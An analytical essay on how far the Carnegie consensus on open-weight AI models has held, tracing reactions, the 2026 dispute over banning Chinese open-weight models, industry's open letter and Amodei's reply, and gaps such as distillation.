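The study does cast doubt on the idea that Bellagio changed many minds. In an earlier forecasting tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. If months of argument barely shifted opinion about AI risk, a few days probably didn't shift it much on a related subject.

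Isch and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. Few had abandoned their original theory, though many understood the problem better. All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, and nobody who had given up replied. Consensus papers have a similar bias because a group that can't agree on a text usually doesn't publish one, so the published record makes agreement look easier than it is.

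### A vocabulary instead of a verdict

Two months before Bellagio, on 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the Columbia Convening, where more than forty people discussed what "open" should mean for AI. A subgroup had prepared a background document. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) used the discussion to develop a framework for describing AI systems. The framework separates components such as datasets, code and weights from attributes such as licences, documentation and safeguards, so that people can say exactly what a developer has opened. They deliberately set no requirements for calling a system open, and they covered unresolved questions and disagreements in an appendix.

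Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) lists 44 participants, 16 of whom became authors of the framework. Readers can therefore see which participants did not, though those 28 may have lacked the time. Carnegie published no separate list of attendees.

The Columbia meeting had an easier task because it aimed to unify people who already favoured openness. Still, some preferred staged release, while others wanted every part of a system to be as open as possible. Brown, Raji, Skowron and Solaiman attended and later signed the Carnegie paper. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an outspoken defender of open models, also attended but did not sign the paper.

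Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* reports that the framework, which still set no single correct level of openness, was published in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, about two years after the meeting. The framework has lasted partly because adopting a vocabulary requires so little, since a company can describe its model precisely and still release it exactly as planned.

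### Choices for a second attempt

Anyone repeating the Carnegie exercise would first have to decide how far apart the participants' views should be. Moderates are more likely to finish a text, and governments may well listen to them. Hard-liners might not agree on a single sentence in three days, but any sentence they did accept would be much stronger evidence that the camps had changed their positions. Either choice is defensible if the organisers publish how they made it.

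The organisers would also have to choose between principles and cases. Principles can cover models that nobody has built yet. Cases go out of date, and people quarrel over the details, but they show whether the signatories mean the same thing. The organisers could describe ten imaginary models, with test results, and ask each person which ones they would release. This would probably test convergence better than adding ten more principles.

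Names help readers judge who supports a text and make it awkward for signatories to change their position later, but people may speak more freely if they aren't named. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes meetings on AI held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The organisers quoted people only with their consent. Readers of such a report can't easily check whether both sides contributed.

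If names do appear, organisations could sign instead of individuals. Their signatures would be better evidence of what the companies intend to do, but their lawyers would probably trim the text to what they were already doing. Individuals could sign a more substantial document, but it would bind nobody. The organisers could also let signatories attach short dissents, as judges do. Readers would then see where the agreement stops, though journalists might quote only the dissents.

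A meeting may not be necessary. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the dispute over AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and attributes it mostly to different predictions and ideas about cause and effect, and less to moral conflict. This approach is cheap and can include people who would never accept an invitation to Bellagio. But the interviewees haven't confirmed that the paper describes their views correctly, or had a chance to respond to each other.

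If there is a meeting, the easiest improvement would be for everyone to rate each point privately before arriving and again before leaving, and for the organisers to publish both sets of ratings, grouped by camp, beside the signed text. This might take each person half an hour. The organisers' main reason to hesitate is that they would have to publish the ratings even if they showed that nobody had changed their mind or that the signers were still divided.

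## How was the paper received, and has the agreement held?

The published response to the Carnegie paper consists mostly of listings and passing citations. For example, the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists Bateman and colleagues' paper on its website with Carnegie's two-sentence summary. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) list the paper in the references of their guidance for developers, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They recommend staged release and structured access, but both ideas are older than the Bellagio meeting, so the citation isn't evidence that the paper persuaded them.

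The paper came closest to official use in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which experts from many countries wrote with the British government's support. They reported a new "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, citing NTIA's report, the Carnegie paper, and a paper that Elizabeth Seger co-wrote at Demos, a British think tank. Seger also signed the Carnegie paper, so these aren't three independent sources. Citing Seger's Demos paper again, the experts added a condition that point 4 lacks, which is that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, so that small increases can't add up without limit.

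In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject a simple choice between open and closed, as the Carnegie paper does, though it isn't among their 101 references. They propose releasing models in tiers. Most models could stay open, but developers might share the weights of the riskiest ones only with vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. They think a model that can't be released safely shouldn't be released at all, which is firmer than anything the Carnegie signatories wrote. If they reached their view independently, it supports the claim of convergence better than a citation would.

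### The first year

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on the same day as the Carnegie paper, according to the notes in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024). The essay's title clashed with point 7, which a Meta employee had just signed, because Meta's licence still contained restrictions that open-source software licences don't allow.

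A week later, on 30 July 2024, NTIA published its report advising against restrictions for the time being. As Dahlgren notes, the agency also found it too hard to extrapolate from current models to say whether open models, overall, pose more marginal risks than benefits. This is close to points 4 and 5, but the paper is unlikely to have made much difference, because NTIA had been working on the question since February.

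California's Senate Bill 1047 was a harder test of the agreement. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them and take precautions against severe harm. Opponents feared that it would make companies responsible for what others did with downloaded copies. Dahlgren counted it among proposals to limit the distribution of open models.

People who could all accept the seven points disagreed about the bill. Lawrence Lessig, one of the signatories, joined the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in urging California to pass it. Lessig had also argued in *The Economist* that developers shouldn't make every AI model freely available, which fits the second half of point 1. Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said that after amendments its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The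 dispute was largely about who should make and enforce the rules, a question the signatories had left open in question 12.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another signatory, co-led their June 2025 report on frontier AI. The group favoured transparency, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. The signatories had made similar suggestions, but so had many others by then, and Cuéllar's part in both documents doesn't show that one shaped the other.

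Company behaviour in this period fitted point 1 fairly well. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples of open models from labs that had mainly released closed ones. It also cites research showing that since 2023, the number of open-weight models and the number of developers making them have grown faster than the number of closed ones. Companies did less well on point 6, which asks them to explain their decisions. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing an assessment of it against the company's own safety framework.

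### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's. ChinaTechNews, in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), describes it as a surprise breakthrough that left the Trump administration and Congress debating how to respond. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

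Businesses that relied on these models objected quickly. On 24 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that nearly 200 start-ups had warned that a ban would kill hundreds of young companies and hand the market to Anthropic. The same day, a group led by large technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

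This ban would have stopped American businesses from using weights that a foreign company had already published, whereas the restrictions debated in 2023 would have stopped developers from publishing weights. Someone who wants strict limits on publication could still consider such a ban useless. Amodei argued that it wouldn't prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The shared opposition to a ban is therefore weaker evidence of agreement about release than it first appears.

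### How the two texts compare with the seven points

| Point | The letter's signers | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open and closed models both have a role, but some models may warrant restriction | Oppose prohibiting open weights, and describe no model that a developer should withhold | Opposes a ban on the whole category, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good |
| 3. Releasing weights tends to enlarge good and bad effects | Stress the good effects, but accept that developers lose control of released weights | Accepts several of the benefits, but stresses that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult |
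| 4. Decisions should depend on marginal risk and benefit, with more testing for more capable models | Want evaluations, and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" | Wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release |
| 5. No major company has clearly released an open model it shouldn't have | Name no such release | Names no such release |

Both texts are compatible with most of what the signatories wrote. Both accept that nobody can recall released weights, but hardly anyone disputed this in 2023, so it is weak evidence that the two sides have moved closer. Their shared rejection of a general ban is stronger evidence, because Anthropic sells closed models and would have gained from a ban.

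The two sides disagree most on point 4, partly over timing. Rules tied to demonstrated harms keep the government from blocking useful models because of a guess, but they come too late for an open model. Testing before release avoids that problem if the tests detect the danger.

Amodei described mandatory testing as close to a consensus, pointing to recent moves by the Trump administration and to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This seems too optimistic a reading of the letter. Its signers endorse evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they do not ask the government to require either.

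He also doesn't say who would run the mandatory tests he proposes, what result would count as a failure, or whether a developer whose model failed could still publish the weights. Without those details, mandatory testing could mean anything from a published report to a government veto. He adds that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government's agreement, and thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. If China didn't take part, a Chinese company could publish a model similar to an American one that had failed a test.

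### Does openness help attackers or defenders?

The letter's signers argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, so that they can find and fix weaknesses. They also say that open models let many teams look for flaws at once, while a few closed models would become single points of failure. Amodei doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and thought it at least as likely to favour attackers.

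The two sides have different threats in mind. The letter's main example is cybersecurity, and Amodei's is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case.

Both could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an open model lets attackers exploit a flaw in a program in ten days, but lets the program's maker find and repair it in five. If users install the repair promptly, releasing the model has helped the defenders. Now suppose the same model lets someone prepare a virus in three months, while a vaccine takes two years to develop and distribute. People are then unprotected for 21 months, and giving the model to more defenders helps only if it greatly shortens that period.

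A developer that publishes a model's weights to help cybersecurity also releases the model's dangerous biological abilities, unless it can remove them first. Amodei says research into training methods that might make open models safer is promising but unfinished. Until such methods work, someone has to weigh the benefits for cybersecurity against the risks in biology.

The seven points don't help much with this. According to point 3, release tends to amplify a model's good and bad effects, "though not always symmetrically". Almost everyone can accept that phrase because it leaves open which effects grow more, and that was what the July 2026 argument was about. This is a question of fact, so better evidence could narrow the disagreement, at least for particular threats.

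### Has any company made a clear mistake since?

Neither side claimed that a particular open model should have stayed closed, and Amodei described the biological danger as one that future models may pose. Point 5 therefore still held after the exchange, though the evidence for it has become less reassuring.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before publishing the model weights in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

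The marginal risk depends on the baseline. gpt-oss seems to have added little compared with the open models already available, but the added risk looks larger against a world without open models, since anyone could now download a model that is close to an expert at troubleshooting and strip out its safeguards. However, a good test score doesn't show that a person with the model can carry out the laboratory work, so these results don't show that releasing any of the models was a mistake.

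Özcan and colleagues describe a case in which two companies appear to have handled similar capabilities very differently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that these benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. They warn, much as the signatories did in 2024, that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety.

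Image models are a stronger challenge to point 5. The *International AI Safety Report* cites several studies that attribute a significant rise in sexual images of children, and of adults who hadn't consented, to the open release of models such as Stable Diffusion. Two of these studies date from 2023, so the signatories could have considered them. Anyone who still accepts point 5 has to believe that Stability AI wasn't a major company, that the benefits of its release outweighed the harm, or that its mistake wasn't clear at the time.

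### Who signed this time

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* gained signers quickly. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, an opinion piece in China's state-run *Global Times*, names four companies and mentions more than 20 others. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports 32 signers by 25 July, including OpenAI. OpenAI seems to have joined shortly after the launch, judging by the TechRadar headline *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. A copy of the letter posted in August lists about 270 organisations.

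Google is on the August list but was not among the signers Xinhua initially named. It had probably joined by 27 July, when Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab that hadn't signed. Constantin also pointed out that Anthropic had made the same case in June, when Washington pulled its Fable 5 model.

Six of the organisations that employed signatories in 2024 either develop AI models or work closely with open ones. Meta, Google, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla signed the 2026 letter, but Anthropic didn't. OpenAI, which employed none of the 2024 signatories, also signed. People from Anthropic and Meta had signed the same text at Bellagio, but two years later the companies couldn't agree on a two-page letter. The comparison is limited because individuals signed in 2024 and organisations signed in 2026.

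The way the two documents were drafted explains some of this. At Bellagio, each side got qualifications added to nearly every claim it disliked. The letter's writers were trying to stop a ban, so they made the case for openness and acknowledged its risks only once, briefly. Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the letter and objected mainly to its claims about safeguards and defence. Anthropic might have been able to sign the letter if it had included a few qualifications like Carnegie's, but they would have made it less useful for lobbying.

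Each side's position also matches its commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them computers. Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, also asked the government to stop sales of powerful chips to China, which would leave Nvidia with fewer customers. These interests may help explain why each side emphasised the risks it did, but they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

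The letter also partly conflicts with point 7, which warns against conflating open models with open-source software. The letter begins with the history of open-source software, and later argues that openness may make AI safer because it made software safer. Meta, Google, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla all endorsed the letter, though someone from each had signed point 7. Point 7's signatories acknowledged important connections between the two, so the comparison isn't a flat contradiction. But they also wrote that experts can't analyse an AI model as fully as ordinary code, and the letter omits that difference.

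### What the seven points hadn't covered

In 2024 the signatories said that most of the companies making release decisions were in Western countries. They listed international rivalry as an open question, and none of the seven points covers what a country should do when a company in a rival country publishes a very capable model. Amodei's greatest worry is that an authoritarian government could build models stronger than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. That worry has little to do with openness, because he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and never publishes.

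The American government could also restrict Chinese models without banning them outright, for example by keeping them out of power stations and government contracts, where a hidden flaw could do serious harm. Such a rule would restrict models because of their country of origin, a reason that appears in none of the seven points. It would do less to prevent misuse by people outside those settings, since an attacker could use an American open model instead. Amodei argued that the weights' country of origin doesn't matter for this risk.

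The other gap is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to a large number of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing than training from scratch. The letter's signers describe distillation as a widely used way to improve and check models, and ask the government not to confuse it with unlawful efforts to extract value from closed ones. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He believes it lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier despite having fewer chips, though not overtake it. The dispute was already political, since the White House had accused China of stealing from Anthropic.

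The two sides agree more than the rhetoric suggests. Both want targeted legal and commercial measures, and neither wants to ban open models to stop distillation. They would probably disagree about which cases are unlawful, and the letter contains no test for distinguishing those from lawful ones.

Distillation also weakens an assumption behind the 2023 debate, that publishing the weights is the point at which a developer loses control of a model's abilities. If a competitor can copy some of those abilities through an ordinary paid service and then publish its own weights, keeping a model closed only delays their spread. In point 4, the signatories asked developers to consider the wider ecosystem, but they discussed other models mainly as background to a release and didn't consider that one company's closed model could help produce another company's open one.
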